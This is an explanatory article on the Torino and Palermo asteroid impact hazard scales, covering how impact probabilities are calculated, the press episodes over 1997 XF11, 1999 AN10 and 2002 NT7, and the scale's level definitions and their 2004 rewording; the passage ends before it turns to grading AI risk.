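# The Torino and Palermo asteroid hazard scales, and whether AI risk can be graded the same way

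## What an asteroid's impact probability means, and why astronomers wanted a scale

Astronomers use the Torino and Palermo scales to rate the possibility that a particular near-Earth object, an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit, will strike Earth. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and is meant for the public, while the Palermo scale is logarithmic and meant for specialists. Both start from a calculated chance of impact, which falls to zero for nearly every object once astronomers have observed it for longer. Scientists introduced the Torino scale in 1999 and the Palermo scale in 2002, after two asteroids had caused confusion in the press. Whether a similar public scale could grade the risks of artificial intelligence depends partly on where the asteroid numbers come from.

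### From a few nights of observations to a probability

A telescope image shows an asteroid's position against the stars but almost nothing about its distance. A second image shows that the asteroid is moving. Astronomers generally need at least three images to fit an orbit, according to the European Space Agency's explainer *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022).

Six numbers define an orbit: its size, its shape, three angles for its orientation, and the asteroid's place along it at a stated time. Software adjusts these numbers until the predicted positions match the measured ones as closely as possible. The measurements carry small errors, typically under an arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), so many slightly different orbits fit almost as well as the best one. The range of possible orbits depends largely on the observation arc, the time span the observations cover, and narrows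 greatly as the arc grows from a few nights to decades.

Astronomers represent the possible orbits as a swarm of virtual asteroids, only one of which is real. A computer simulates the swarm's motion under the gravity of the Sun and planets. Members with slightly shorter orbital periods get ahead of the others, so over the years the swarm stretches along the orbit into a long, thin tube.

To see which of the possible orbits hit Earth, astronomers slice the tube where it passes Earth, along a flat surface perpendicular to the asteroid's incoming velocity called the target plane. *NEOForCE* (2025) describes this method, in which the range of possible positions appears on the plane as an ellipse and Earth as a circle. The impact probability is the share of the orbits consistent with the observations, weighted by likelihood, that fall inside the circle on a given date. The circle is larger than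 Earth because gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. *The partial banana mapping* (2019) gives its radius as Earth's radius times √(1 + v²/u²), where v is Earth's escape velocity of about 11.2 km/s and u is the object's speed before Earth's gravity acts on it. The circle's radius is about 1.25 times Earth's at 15 km/s and about 2.5 times Earth's at 5 km/s.

The simplest way to estimate an impact probability is to simulate many possible orbits and count how many hit Earth. In *NEOviz* (2024), a reconstruction of the 2004 forecast for the asteroid Apophis, 115 of 10,000 simulated orbits hit Earth, a probability of 1.15%.

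Two independent systems now do this work every day. Sentry runs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, and NEODyS runs at the University of Pisa, with a duplicate in Valladolid, Spain. The first version of Sentry saved time by testing virtual asteroids only along the central line of the uncertainty region. Its successor, described in JPL's *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021), picks random points throughout the region. It also accounts for the Yarkovsky effect, the slight push a spinning asteroid gets from giving off the Sun's heat.

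An asteroid's impact probability describes what astronomers know about its path, which is already definite and either meets Earth or does not. The probability therefore depends on assumptions as well as measurements, especially when there are few measurements. An extreme case is 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that hit Earth the day after its discovery. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) reports that four observations over 43 minutes give an impact probability of 63%, 4.4% or 2.4%, depending on which of three starting assumptions about the likely orbits is used. Seven observations over 99 minutes give 100% under all three.

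The assumptions matter less with longer arcs, but they always matter somewhat. JPL's *Frequently Asked Questions for Impact Risk Assessment* says that differences of about a factor of ten between Sentry and NEODyS are ordinary, but that the two show excellent agreement on the more serious cases. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) attributes such differences mainly to the poorly known statistics of errors in the position measurements.

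### How hard it would hit

A warning also has to convey what the impact would do. Astronomers describe this with impact energy, the kinetic energy (½MV²) that the object would release, measured in megatons of TNT (MT). The orbit gives the speed V precisely, but the mass M is hard to determine because the object appears only as a point of light.

Astronomers start with an asteroid's absolute magnitude H, a measure of intrinsic brightness in which lower numbers mean brighter objects. A large dark asteroid and a small pale one can have the same H, so to calculate a diameter astronomers must assume an albedo p, the fraction of sunlight the surface reflects, and then apply D = 1329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p. To calculate the mass, they also assume a spherical shape and a density.

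A hypothetical asteroid with H = 24 and an impact speed of 20 km/s shows how much the assumptions matter. That speed is the average for asteroids according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025). With the standard albedo and density that Chesley and colleagues recommend for unexamined asteroids, the object is 54 metres across and carries about 10 MT. If it belongs to the dark, carbon-rich C class, it is 86 metres across and carries about 21 MT. If it belongs to the brighter, stony S class, it is 50 metres across and carries about 8 MT. The C-class object has five times the volume of the S-class one but only two and a half times the energy, because dark asteroids tend to be less dense. Chesley and colleagues call this a lucky accident of nature, because it lets them estimate mass from brightness alone to within a factor of about two in most cases. The brightness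 can also be wrong by half a magnitude, which doubles or halves the mass estimate again. Long-period comets can arrive three times as fast as asteroids, which gives them nine times the energy for the same mass.

Astronomers can also use an asteroid's impact energy to compare its risk with the background rate, the average yearly frequency of impacts of at least that energy from all objects, known and unknown. For objects over a kilometre wide, *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years, or roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance per century. The rate for small objects is less certain. For those over 10 metres, the same model gives about a quarter of the rate estimated from observed fireballs. Earth faces the background risk anyway, so a newly found asteroid with a far lower chance of impact adds almost nothing to it.

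### Why the probability rises before it falls

Suppose, for illustration, that an asteroid will miss Earth's centre by 100,000 km and that Earth's effective width is 20,000 km (about right for an approach at 9 km/s). The asteroid's possible positions lie along a line through Earth on the target plane, in a normal distribution centred on the true position. The table shows the impact probability as the uncertainty, here the standard deviation, shrinks. The last column is for a second asteroid heading for the centre of Earth's disc.

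| Uncertainty | Will miss by 100,000 km | Will hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 km | 4.8% | 8% |
| 30,000 km | 0.1% | 26% |
| 20,000 km | about 3 in a million | 38% |
| 3,000 km | effectively zero | 99.9% |

At first the possible positions cover so much space that Earth is a small patch near the middle of them, and the two asteroids look alike. New observations concentrate the same total probability in a shorter stretch of the line, so Earth's share rises as long as Earth remains well inside that stretch. For the asteroid that misses, the share peaks when the uncertainty equals the miss distance, at about 0.24 times Earth's width divided by that distance, so closer misses peak higher. After the peak, Earth lies in the tail of the distribution, where probability drops extremely fast. For the asteroid that hits, Earth stays in the middle and the probability climbs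 to 100%.

In real cases the probability changes less smoothly, because the best estimate moves with each new batch of observations. The rise is also less common than popular accounts suggest. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for Impact Risk Assessment*, the threat from most listed objects simply declines. This fits the arithmetic, since the probability for an asteroid that will miss by about as much as the initial uncertainty starts near its peak and can barely rise. The probability climbs for objects that really will pass close, and those are the ones that reach the news.

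Almost every alarm ends with the impact probability at zero. In *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, D'Abramo (2010) argues formally that this is a reason to discount the calculated probability. He divides the number of asteroids of a given size that hit Earth each year by the number that Sentry lists each year as possible impactors. For an object of about 300 metres the result is below one in a million, compared with the 1 in 38 that the monitoring systems calculated for Apophis in December 2004.

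The two figures measure different things. D'Abramo's ratio takes no account of the calculated value, as he accepts, so it is an average over a list made up largely of objects with minute probabilities. An object with a probability of 1 in 38 is very unusual on that list. The general rarity of impacts also doesn't lower that probability once observations have shown that the asteroid will pass close to Earth, because orbits that pass narrowly to one side of Earth are about as rare as orbits that hit. If the calculations are sound, about one in 38 of the objects given that probability should hit. Too few objects have reached a probability that high for anyone to check this by counting.

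### 1997 XF11

In March 1998 a warning about a possible asteroid impact went out before anyone had calculated its probability. Jim Scotti had discovered the asteroid, 1997 XF11, the previous December, and it was one to two kilometres wide. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects the world's asteroid positions for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). On 11 March, using observations spanning 88 days, he issued a circular forecasting that the asteroid would pass about 46,000 km from Earth on 26 October 2028 and was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. His press note described a collision as unlikely but "not entirely out of the question", and the American Astronomical Society's press officer e-mailed it to science journalists.

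*The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) gives the fullest account, though Chapman was not a neutral observer, as he was a planetary scientist who had pressed Marsden to consult his colleagues. Astronomers who read the circular divided Earth's area by the area of a circle as wide as the stated uncertainty, and got a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. For an object large enough to threaten civilisation, that would have justified the headlines. But the uncertainty region was a thin line, more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and it passed to one side of Earth. Donald Yeomans and Paul Chodas at JPL obtained the full data that evening and within fifteen minutes found a probability of effectively zero. The nominal distance was small only because the middle of the line happened to lie near Earth.

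By then the story had spread widely. The Christian Science Monitor's *Close Encounters Of the Asteroid Kind* raised the question of whether the asteroid would hit. Marsden stood by his statement through the next day. According to Sawyer's Washington Post report, *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, Marsden and his staff were partway through a day of television interviews when they heard about JPL's new prediction from reporters. Several outlets then described a dispute among astronomers.

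The episode ended publicly with a precovery, the finding of an object in archived images taken before its discovery. Eleanor Helin and Ken Lawrence of JPL found 1997 XF11 on films they had taken at Palomar Observatory in 1990. This extended the observation arc from three months to eight years, and the predicted miss distance rose to about 960,000 km. The New York Post ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

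Marsden took the outcome as a vindication. In *1997 XF11* (1999), he argues that the images turned up quickly because his centre had published the asteroid's predicted positions for 1990. Chapman replies that the images changed the estimated miss distance but not the chance of impact. Chapman is right about the 2028 date, and Chodas (1999), in *Orbit Uncertainties, Keyholes, and Collision Probabilities*, confirms that the observations available on 11 March already gave an impact probability of essentially zero.

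Marsden has a better case for the years after 2028. The 2028 uncertainty region contained a few narrow "keyholes", places where Earth's gravity would bend the asteroid onto a path that hits Earth on a later return. He and Chodas both put the chance of such an impact, in 2037 or 2040, at around 1 in 100,000, and the 1990 images did rule it out. Marsden considered this chance large compared with the yearly risk from an unknown object of the same size. Chapman compared it with the background risk over the whole interval, which seems fairer. At the rate in *NEOMOD 3*, the chance of an impact by some object over a kilometre wide in forty years is 6 or 7 in 100,000. In any case, Marsden worked out the keyholes only after the announcement.

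### 1999 AN10

A year later, another team tried to do everything properly. Andrea Milani, Steven Chesley and Giovanni Valsecchi, working in Italy, analysed 1999 AN10, a newly found asteroid roughly a mile wide. They found no possible impact in 2027, when it would pass close to Earth, but one keyhole led to an impact in 2039, with a chance of about one in a billion. *The Case of NEO 1999AN10* (Morrison, 1999), a file of the messages that followed, shows that the team sent the manuscript to colleagues on 26 March and asked them to look for faults. Nobody objected to the main conclusion, and on 6 April the team posted the manuscript on a website without a press release.

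On 13 April Benny Peiser, a British anthropologist who ran an e-mail newsletter on impacts, came across the paper. He told his readers that the asteroid was on a "potential collision course" and that nobody seemed willing to inform the public. Peiser agreed that the risk was no cause for worry, but he objected to the secrecy. The three researchers answered that the paper was on an ordinary preprint page while under review, and that a one-in-a-billion chance of impact forty years away did not warrant a press conference. They also feared that if they announced a possible collision in April and withdrew it in July, people would accuse them of raising a false alarm.

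The Boston Globe ran the story the next day under a headline about an asteroid that "may tango with Earth". The article gave the odds correctly and compared them with the greater risk from unknown objects, but the episode was still recorded as a blunder. ESA's *Deep impact?* (1999), published that September, describes astronomers announcing a prediction and quickly retracting it, but the messages in Morrison's file do not support that account.

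The probability then rose and fell much as the arithmetic suggested it would. In May, Frank Zoltowski, an amateur observer in Woomera, Australia, recovered the asteroid. The refined orbit brought the possible 2027 pass down to 39,000 km, with keyholes leading to impacts in 2044 and 2046, and the highest chance of impact rose to about one in a million. In July, two German amateurs found the asteroid's trail on Palomar plates from 1955, which extended the observation arc to 44 years. This moved the 2027 pass out to about 389,000 km, clear of the keyholes, and ruled out an impact before 2076. Boyle reported the result for MSNBC in *Another asteroid threat defused* (1999).

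### The case for a common scale

Careful review had not kept 1999 AN10 out of the newspapers, and part of the problem was wording. Peiser had deliberately reused Marsden's phrase about a collision not being entirely out of the question. Chapman replied that the same words now described two probabilities a million times apart, one of which would have deserved worldwide headlines and the other none. Numbers alone were little better, since few readers have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. Chodas expected a growing number of objects to have a small chance of impact for a time, as surveys found more asteroids and new methods detected less likely impacts.

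Astronomers responded to the problem in two ways. First, the IAU began drafting voluntary guidelines, modeled on the review of 1999 AN10, under which researchers would submit a prediction to a panel of experts before publishing it. At a workshop in Turin in June 1999, Milani put a covered transparency on the projector. He told the meeting that it described another asteroid with some chance of hitting Earth, and that he would follow whatever rules the participants agreed on. Under their rules, the asteroid, 1998 OX4, was too small and too unlikely to hit Earth to need review, so he uncovered the transparency on the final day.

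Astronomers also wanted a shared scale. In 1997, Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed a five-point hazard scale that combined the probability of an impact with its energy. In ESA's 1999 article, he compared it to the Richter scale, saying that a Californian would shrug at a forecast of a magnitude 1 earthquake but not at a magnitude 6. Colleagues argued over whether to allow decimals and whether to measure against the background rate. Some worried that the public would be confused if an asteroid's rating changed from week to week, but Chapman replied that hurricane ratings change in the same way. The Turin workshop endorsed a revised version that ran to 10 and was named the Torino scale, after the city's Italian name.

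However, a scale can't correct a wrong input. In March 1998, Binzel rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 out of 5, higher than he had imagined any object would ever score. He based the rating on a 1 in 1,000 chance of impact, which JPL's calculation had already reduced to zero.

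## How the Torino scale turns probability and energy into a level

Binzel had been trying to interest other astronomers in a hazard scale for several years before he rated 1997 XF11 a 3.5. According to Rayl (2005, *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*), he first described the idea in 1992, over dinner in Boston with Carl Sagan and Louis Friedman, co-founders of the Planetary Society. Friedman persuaded him to write it up for the society's magazine, and in 1995 Binzel presented the five-point scale at a United Nations conference as "A Near-Earth Object Hazard Index". It was published in 1997 with the other conference papers.

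Rayl reports that the proposal started discussions but did not take root, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Odds of Getting Hit by an Asteroid*, astronomers "chose not to adopt it". Four years later Binzel had a better case, because the confusion over 1997 XF11 and 1999 AN10 was fresh and new search programmes were quickly adding to the list of known asteroids. One programme, LINEAR, which used technology from satellite surveillance, had already found 228 new near-Earth objects, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*.

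Some of those who heard Binzel at Turin in June 1999 still had doubts. Jonathan Tate of the campaign group Spaceguard UK circulated his notes on the meeting, *A "Hot Debrief" on the Workshop on "International Monitoring Programs* (Tate, 1999), which mention that he had already drawn up his own scale for talking to the British public and media. David Morrison of NASA remarked that "people just don't understand probability". The astronomer Syuzo Isobe thought the index was a good tool for lectures but a poor one for the mass media, which had caused most of the trouble.

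Accounts of the scale's adoption differ slightly. *Dealing With the Impact Hazard*, an IAU press release of 22 July 1999, described the scale's adoption at the workshop as perhaps the meeting's most immediately practical result. The IAU had co-sponsored the workshop. MIT News announced the same day, to coincide with a United Nations space conference in Vienna, that the IAU had "officially endorsed" the scale. NASA now credits the IAU with adopting it. The IAU seems to have endorsed a decision that the workshop had already made.

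Donald Yeomans of JPL told the Los Angeles Times that nobody would issue a Torino number until other scientists had checked the calculations. Joe Montani, of the University of Arizona's Spacewatch search programme, disliked the delay and wanted to know everything about a new object as soon as possible.

### The axes and the boundaries

A Torino level applies to one possible impact on one date. Astronomers plot the impact energy E, in megatons, against the impact probability p on a chart, and read off the level from the region where the point falls. Mulligan and Chapman's *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes* describes the chart as a technical definition for scientists and science communicators. The public gets the number, its colour and a sentence or two of text.

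An asteroid with several possible impacts has a level for each, and astronomers usually quote the highest. Chesley and colleagues list eight possible impacts by 1997 XF11 between 2039 and 2048, as they stood before the 1990 images were found. Five are at level 1 and three at level 0, so the asteroid's overall level would have been 1.

Energy divides the chart at 1 MT, 100 MT and 100,000 MT. Below 1 MT the level is 0, however likely the impact. An impact of 1 to 100 MT would cause local destruction, one of 100 to 100,000 MT regional devastation, and anything larger a global catastrophe. For an asteroid of standard density arriving at 20 km/s, the three limits correspond to diameters of about 25 metres, 115 metres and 1.2 kilometres.

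The chart has probability thresholds at 1% and 99%. Any object of 1 MT or more that reaches 1% is rated at least level 3. At 99%, astronomers treat the impact as certain, and the level rises to 8, 9 or 10 depending only on the energy.

The remaining boundaries slope, because a larger object needs a smaller probability to reach the same level. Each sloping line joins the points where the product

S = E × p^(3/2)

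has one fixed value: 0.0001, 0.1 or 100. The exponent of 3/2 means that an object with a thousand times the energy crosses the line at a hundredth of the probability. The full set of conditions is as follows.

| Level | Colour | Impact probability | Impact energy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | any | under 1 MT | any |
| 0 | White | under 1% | 1 MT or more | under 0.0001 |
| 1 | Green | under 1% | 1 MT or more | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
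| 2 | Yellow | under 1% | over 100 MT | 0.1 to 100 |
| 3 | Yellow | 1% to 99% | 1 to 100 MT | any |
| 4 | Yellow | 1% to 99% | 100 to 100,000 MT | under 100 |
| 5 | Orange | 1% to 99% | 100 to 100,000 MT | 100 or more |
| 6 | Orange | under 1% | over 100,000 MT | 100 or more |
| 7 | Orange | 1% to 99% | 100,000 MT or more | any |
| 8 | Red | 99% or more | 1 to 100 MT | any |
| 9 | Red | 99% or more | 100 to 100,000 MT | any |
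| 10 | Red | 99% or more | 100,000 MT or more | any |

Chesley and colleagues describe the sloping lines in nearly the same way. They print the exponent as −3/2, but this must be a sign error, since it would mean that larger objects needed higher probabilities. Their examples confirm the positive sign. S is above 0.0001 for ten of the eleven possible impacts they label level 1, and below 0.0001 for every impact they leave at level 0.

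The exception is a possible impact in 2030 by 2000 SG344, a very small object that may have been a piece of an old spacecraft. The impact has an energy of 1.1 MT and a chance of 1 in 500, which gives an S of 0.000098, and Chesley and colleagues put it at level 1. A possible impact in 2024 by 2001 VK5, with 66,000 MT and a chance of about 1 in 770,000, also has an S of 0.000098, but they put it at level 0. Rounding in the published figures is enough to explain the difference. A drawback of any whole-number scale is that nearly identical cases can get different levels.

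In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel explains that level 1 corresponds to probabilities comparable to the yearly chance of an impact by any object of the same size. Large impacts are rarer than small ones, so the line falls as energy rises. The yearly rate that Chesley and colleagues adopted, from a different source, lies inside the level 1 band at every energy from about 4 MT to 100 million MT. It is nearer the bottom of the band for the largest objects and nearer the top for small ones.

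The bands are also wide. For any object of 100 MT or more, level 1 spans a hundredfold range of probability. The probabilities from Sentry and NEODyS ordinarily differ by only a factor of ten, so the two systems will often give the same level.

The descriptions of the levels were reworded in late 2004, but Binzel did not change the boundaries between them. In MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, he says that the calculations "are still exactly the same". No asteroid has yet been rated in the upper half of the scale. In 1999 Chodas thought the odds of seeing anything above 1 were very small, and only three asteroids have since been rated higher: Apophis (4 in 2004), 2004 VD17 (2 for about three months in 2006) and 2024 YR4 (3 in 2025).

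### Apophis at its peak

At the height of the alarm in December 2004, Apophis had an impact energy of about 1,460 MT and an impact probability of about 2.7%. The energy lies between 100 and 100,000 MT and the probability between 1% and 99%, which leaves only levels 4 and 5. The choice between them depends on S, which is the probability raised to the power 3/2 and multiplied by the energy. Here 0.027 to the power 3/2 is 0.0044, and multiplying by 1,460 gives an S of about 6.5. This is far below 100, so the level is 4.

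The probability and energy only had to be roughly right to give this level. At a probability of 2.7%, any energy from 100 MT to about 22,500 MT would have given the same level, so the usual factor-of-two error in an asteroid's mass made no difference. At an energy of 1,460 MT, any probability from 1% to about 17% would also have given that level.

The table below gives the probability at which each level begins for objects of three energies: that of Apophis, 10 MT and 100 million MT. The last is the usual estimate for the Chicxulub impact in Mexico, which probably killed off the dinosaurs. A dash means that an object of that energy can't be at that level.

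| Level | 10 MT | 1,460 MT (Apophis) | 100 million MT (Chicxulub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 | – | 1 in 600 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1% | – | – |
| 4 | – | 1% | – |
| 5 | – | 17% | – |
| 6 | – | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| 7 | – | – | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | – | – |
| 9 | – | 99% | – |
| 10 | – | – | 99% |

No object can pass through all eleven levels. As its impact probability rises, an asteroid like Apophis goes from level 0 to 1, 2, 4, 5 and then 9.

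The same arithmetic applies to the two scares that led to the scale. The one-in-a-billion chance that put 1999 AN10 in the newspapers in April 1999 would have been a 0, about a thousand times too small for level 1. Binzel told the Los Angeles Times that 1997 XF11 would have been a 1, and ESA says the same, which is correct for the possible impacts after 2028. For 2028 itself, the new scale would have given a 2, based on the 1 in 1,000 chance that Binzel used in March 1998 and the energy of 240,000 MT that Chesley and colleagues give. This is milder than 3.5 out of 5, but the correct level for 2028 was 0.

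### Small impacts and very large ones

A 10 MT asteroid, such as the 54-metre example in the previous section, can only be at level 0, 1, 3 or 8. Level 2 is impossible because an object under 100 MT reaches a 1% impact probability before S reaches 0.1. Levels 4 to 7, 9 and 10 require more energy. Every probability from 1% to 99% is level 3, so an asteroid with a 1% chance of destroying a city has the same level as one with a 98% chance.

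This conflicts with the statement in level 3 that new observations will most likely return the object to 0. That statement is sound at an impact probability of 1% or 3% but false at 98%. In practice, an asteroid on course for Earth would probably not spend long between those values, because that probability climbs steeply once the uncertainty in the asteroid's predicted position is smaller than Earth. But the asteroid would move from level 3 to level 8 only after officials had good reason to start planning.

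The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 had an energy of about 0.5 MT. It broke more than 3,600 windows and injured around 1,500 people. Nobody had seen it coming, but even a completely certain prediction would have been rated 0, because the energy was below 1 MT. Level 0 is coloured white and means "no hazard". The 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia, had an estimated energy of 3 to 10 MT, six to twenty times as much, and a certain prediction of it would have been rated 8 out of 10.

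There is a case for setting a minimum energy. Between 2000 and 2013, sensors that monitor for secret nuclear tests detected 26 asteroid explosions in the atmosphere of between 1 and 600 kilotons, or about two a year. Most did no harm. Without a minimum, every small asteroid that astronomers spotted on its way in would have to be rated red, because its collision would be certain. The first would have been 2008 TC3, which hit Earth the day after its discovery. NASA gives this reasoning in its text for level 0, which covers bodies that burn up and occasional meteorite falls that rarely cause damage. Chelyabinsk fits neither description. A minimum of 0.1 or 0.2 MT would have included it while still excluding nearly all of the harmless cases, though Binzel set his minimum fourteen years before that explosion.

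At the other extreme, an object with the energy of the dinosaur-killer moves directly from level 2 to level 6 when its impact probability reaches 1 in 10,000, where S is exactly 100. The closest real example is the comet C/2013 A1, which astronomers in March 2013 gave a 1 in 1,250 chance of hitting Mars, with an energy between 5 million and 24 billion MT. It was a 6 on the Martian equivalent of the scale at both ends of that range, which differ by a factor of nearly 5,000.

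Below an impact probability of 1 in 10,000, the scale assigns surprisingly low levels to objects of this size. Chesley and colleagues compare impacts by expected energy (energy multiplied by probability) and find that the Torino scale underrates very large impacts and overrates small ones. A dinosaur-killer with a 1 in 2 million chance of hitting has an expected energy of 50 MT and would be a green 1. Apophis was a yellow 4 with a lower expected energy, about 39 MT at its peak.

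Whether this is a fault depends on what the level is meant to measure. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an impact should care about the expected damage, and by that standard the scale is too lenient with the largest objects. Binzel wanted to measure how far a prediction stands out from the ordinary risk, and a 1 in 2 million chance of being hit by one of the largest objects stands out much less than a 2.7% chance of being hit by an object the size of Apophis. His choice seems reasonable for a scale meant to tell newspaper readers whether something unusual has happened, but it means that a higher level does not always indicate greater expected damage.

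The order of the numbers has the same limitation higher up the scale. A certain impact of 10 MT is an 8, even though almost anyone would prefer it to a 98% chance of a 100,000 MT impact, which could threaten civilisation but is only a 7. Binzel evidently wanted red to mean a definite collision, which required ranking some small but certain impacts above very likely large ones.

### Why the date is missing

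The level does not depend on how soon the impact would happen. Chesley and colleagues point out that an object gets the same score whether it is due in 90 days or 90 years. With 90 years' warning of an asteroid like Apophis, astronomers would almost certainly find out whether it would hit by observing it again, and engineers would have time to build a spacecraft to deflect it if necessary. Ninety days would leave time for little except evacuating people.

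Binzel knowingly left the time remaining before a possible impact out of the level. He concedes in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* that an impact prediction has several dimensions and that no single number can represent them perfectly. He put probability and energy into the level and recommended that scientists report it "inseparably with the date of close encounter", so that the date would convey the urgency. People already know how to think about a date, but very few know what to make of 1 in 60,000 or 1,460 MT, so it is sensible to combine the two unfamiliar quantities into a level and report the date as it is. A level that included the time remaining would also rise as the date approached, even if astronomers had learned nothing new.

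The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies on other people to keep the level and the year together. A headline with room for "level 4" may not have room for the year. The descriptions of the levels partly make up for this by tying the recommended response to a time limit from level 3 upwards, such as a decade for levels 3 to 5 and three decades for level 6.

Binzel also restricted the scale to impacts within the next hundred years. This fits his aim of grading how much public concern an encounter warrants, since hardly anyone now alive needs to worry about an impact in the 23rd century, and astronomers will have many chances to observe the object before then. The exact figure is presumably just a round number. Later impacts have no level, which is different from a level of 0. Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* cites Bennu and 1950 DA, two well-studied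 asteroids whose possible impacts are more than a century away, in 2880 for 1950 DA.

Because of the limit, an asteroid can gain a Torino level just because time has passed. An asteroid with a possible impact in 2130 has no level in 2026 but will get one in 2030, even if nobody has looked at it in the meantime.

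## The words attached to each level and the rewording of 2004

Astronomers can use the words attached to each Torino level to report a calculation, such as a 1% chance of an impact that would devastate a region. They can also use them to say how unusual the result is compared with the risk that Earth faces anyway, and to advise people how to respond. Binzel's 1999 descriptions were clear enough about the calculation, but readers misunderstood the advice, so he and his colleagues rewrote the descriptions without changing the calculation.

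### The two versions

Infoplease's *A Richter Scale for Close Encounter Asteroids* gives the 1999 headings. NASA gives the revised ones, with a recommended response for most levels.

| Level | 1999 heading | Revised heading | Response in the revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Events having no practical consequences | No hazard | None |
| 1 | Events meriting careful monitoring | Normal | No public attention or concern |
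| 2 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers | Attention by astronomers; no public attention or concern |
| 3, 4 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers | Attention by astronomers, and by the public and officials if the encounter is under a decade away |
| 5 | Threatening events | Threatening | Critical attention by astronomers; perhaps government planning if under a decade away |
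| 6 | Threatening events | Threatening | The same, but if under three decades away |
| 7 | Threatening events | Threatening | International contingency planning |
| 8, 9, 10 | Certain collisions | Certain collisions | None |

The 1999 headings advised monitoring or concern but didn't specify who should respond. Binzel told Rayl that he had written the first version as much for astronomers as for the public. To an astronomer, "careful monitoring" meant that an object had a small chance of hitting Earth and that somebody should keep track of it, but the public took it to mean that scientists were worried. Before the revision, Mulligan and Chapman had also remarked that nobody expected ordinary people to monitor an asteroid.

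The 1999 text for level 1 offered some reassurance. It described the chance of collision as very small and said the object would almost certainly move to level 0. The 2005 text puts the reassurance first, calling level 1 a routine discovery that "poses no unusual level of danger", with no cause for public attention or concern. It adds that new observations will very likely return the object to level 0.

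Level 2 changed the most. In 1999 it shared a heading with levels 3 and 4, and the text described yellow objects as more likely to hit than anything Earth typically faces over a few decades. The revised text describes a level 2 object as making a "somewhat close but not highly unusual pass", which may become a routine discovery as searches expand. An asteroid with the same energy and impact probability therefore merited concern under the old text but merits no public concern under the new one.

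Under the new text, levels 3 and 4 merit public attention only if the possible impact is less than a decade away. Binzel explained that a 2% chance of impact means odds of about 50 to 1 that the threat will disappear with enough data, and that more than ten years leaves time to collect the data. Adler (2005) misreported the condition by omitting level 3 in *Impact risk scale revised*, which told readers of Astronomy magazine that public attention was merited only for a regionally damaging impact within a decade.

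From level 5 upwards, the text no longer forecasts a return to level 0, and any advice is for astronomers and governments. The level 5 text doesn't mention public attention, though an object that calls for government planning presumably deserves some. The red levels give the damage and average frequency of such impacts, without advice. Officials would be issuing their own instructions by then, but the scale has no instructions for ordinary people at any level.

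### 2002 NT7

In July 2002, while the old wording was still in force, a level 1 asteroid made headlines around the world. The LINEAR search programme had found the asteroid, 2002 NT7, earlier that month. It was about two kilometres wide, and both monitoring systems found a possible impact on 1 February 2019. JPL put the chance at six in a million and the European team at sixteen in a million (Britt, 2002, *NASA Scientists Call British Media's Asteroid Hype Unethical Rubbish*). Both teams rated it 1, according to Sky & Telescope's *No Asteroid Strike in 2019* (2002).

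Mulligan and Chapman place NT7 near the boundary between levels 0 and 1, and David Morrison of NASA described it as "0 or 1" in a newsletter that week, SpaceRef's *NEO News (07/25/02) Confusion on 2002 NT7* (2002). Both ratings seem too low. At standard density and an impact speed of 28 km/s, a two-kilometre asteroid has about a million megatons of energy. An object with that energy is at level 1 if its impact probability is between about 1 in 4.6 million and 1 in 46,000. The European estimate for NT7, about 1 in 62,000, was near the top of that range, so NT7 was close to level 2.

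The two teams posted their results on technical websites without an announcement. On 24 July, BBC News' *Space rock 'on collision course'* (2002) reported that the asteroid was "on an impact course with Earth", although the uncertainties were large. The article gave the asteroid's value on the technical Palermo scale, 0.06, and explained that no object had scored above zero before, but it didn't give the odds or the Torino level. It also quoted Benny Peiser, the newsletter editor who had publicised 1999 AN10, calling NT7 the most threatening object in the short history of asteroid detection. His claim was true only in comparison with other asteroids that were also very unlikely to hit. Mulligan and Chapman liken it to naming the worst transport disaster of a century less than a year old.

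Other British newspapers followed the next day. Donald Yeomans of JPL told Britt that most of his six interviews with BBC reporters had begun with the assumption that there would be a collision. A 13-year-old British boy e-mailed Morrison to ask what the government was going to do, because the news had worried him and his younger brother. By the end of the month new observations had ruled out the 2019 impact. Sky & Telescope credits the final ones to an Austrian amateur, Erich Meyer, who made them while most professionals were travelling to a conference in Berlin.

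David Whitehouse, who wrote the BBC article, defended it as completely accurate. In a letter reprinted in *NEO News (08/06/02) Last words on NT7* (Morrison, 2002), he pointed out that astronomers themselves had said there was "almost" no chance of impact and that the probability was "not zero". The gap between those phrases, he wrote, left journalists a lot of room. Morrison replied that by this rule a newspaper could report engineers' warnings that the Space Shuttle might explode on its next launch.

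Morrison is right about the headline, since an orbit that allows a tiny chance of collision is not a collision course. But Whitehouse had found a real gap, because astronomers could not honestly say that the chance was zero and had no agreed way of saying that it was too small to matter. Binzel proposed that week, in remarks quoted in Morrison's newsletter, that every astronomer repeat the same sentence about level 0 and level 1 objects: "we are carefully monitoring it, with no cause for public concern". The second half of that sentence went into the revised scale, and Binzel later dropped the first half.

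### When the new words came into use

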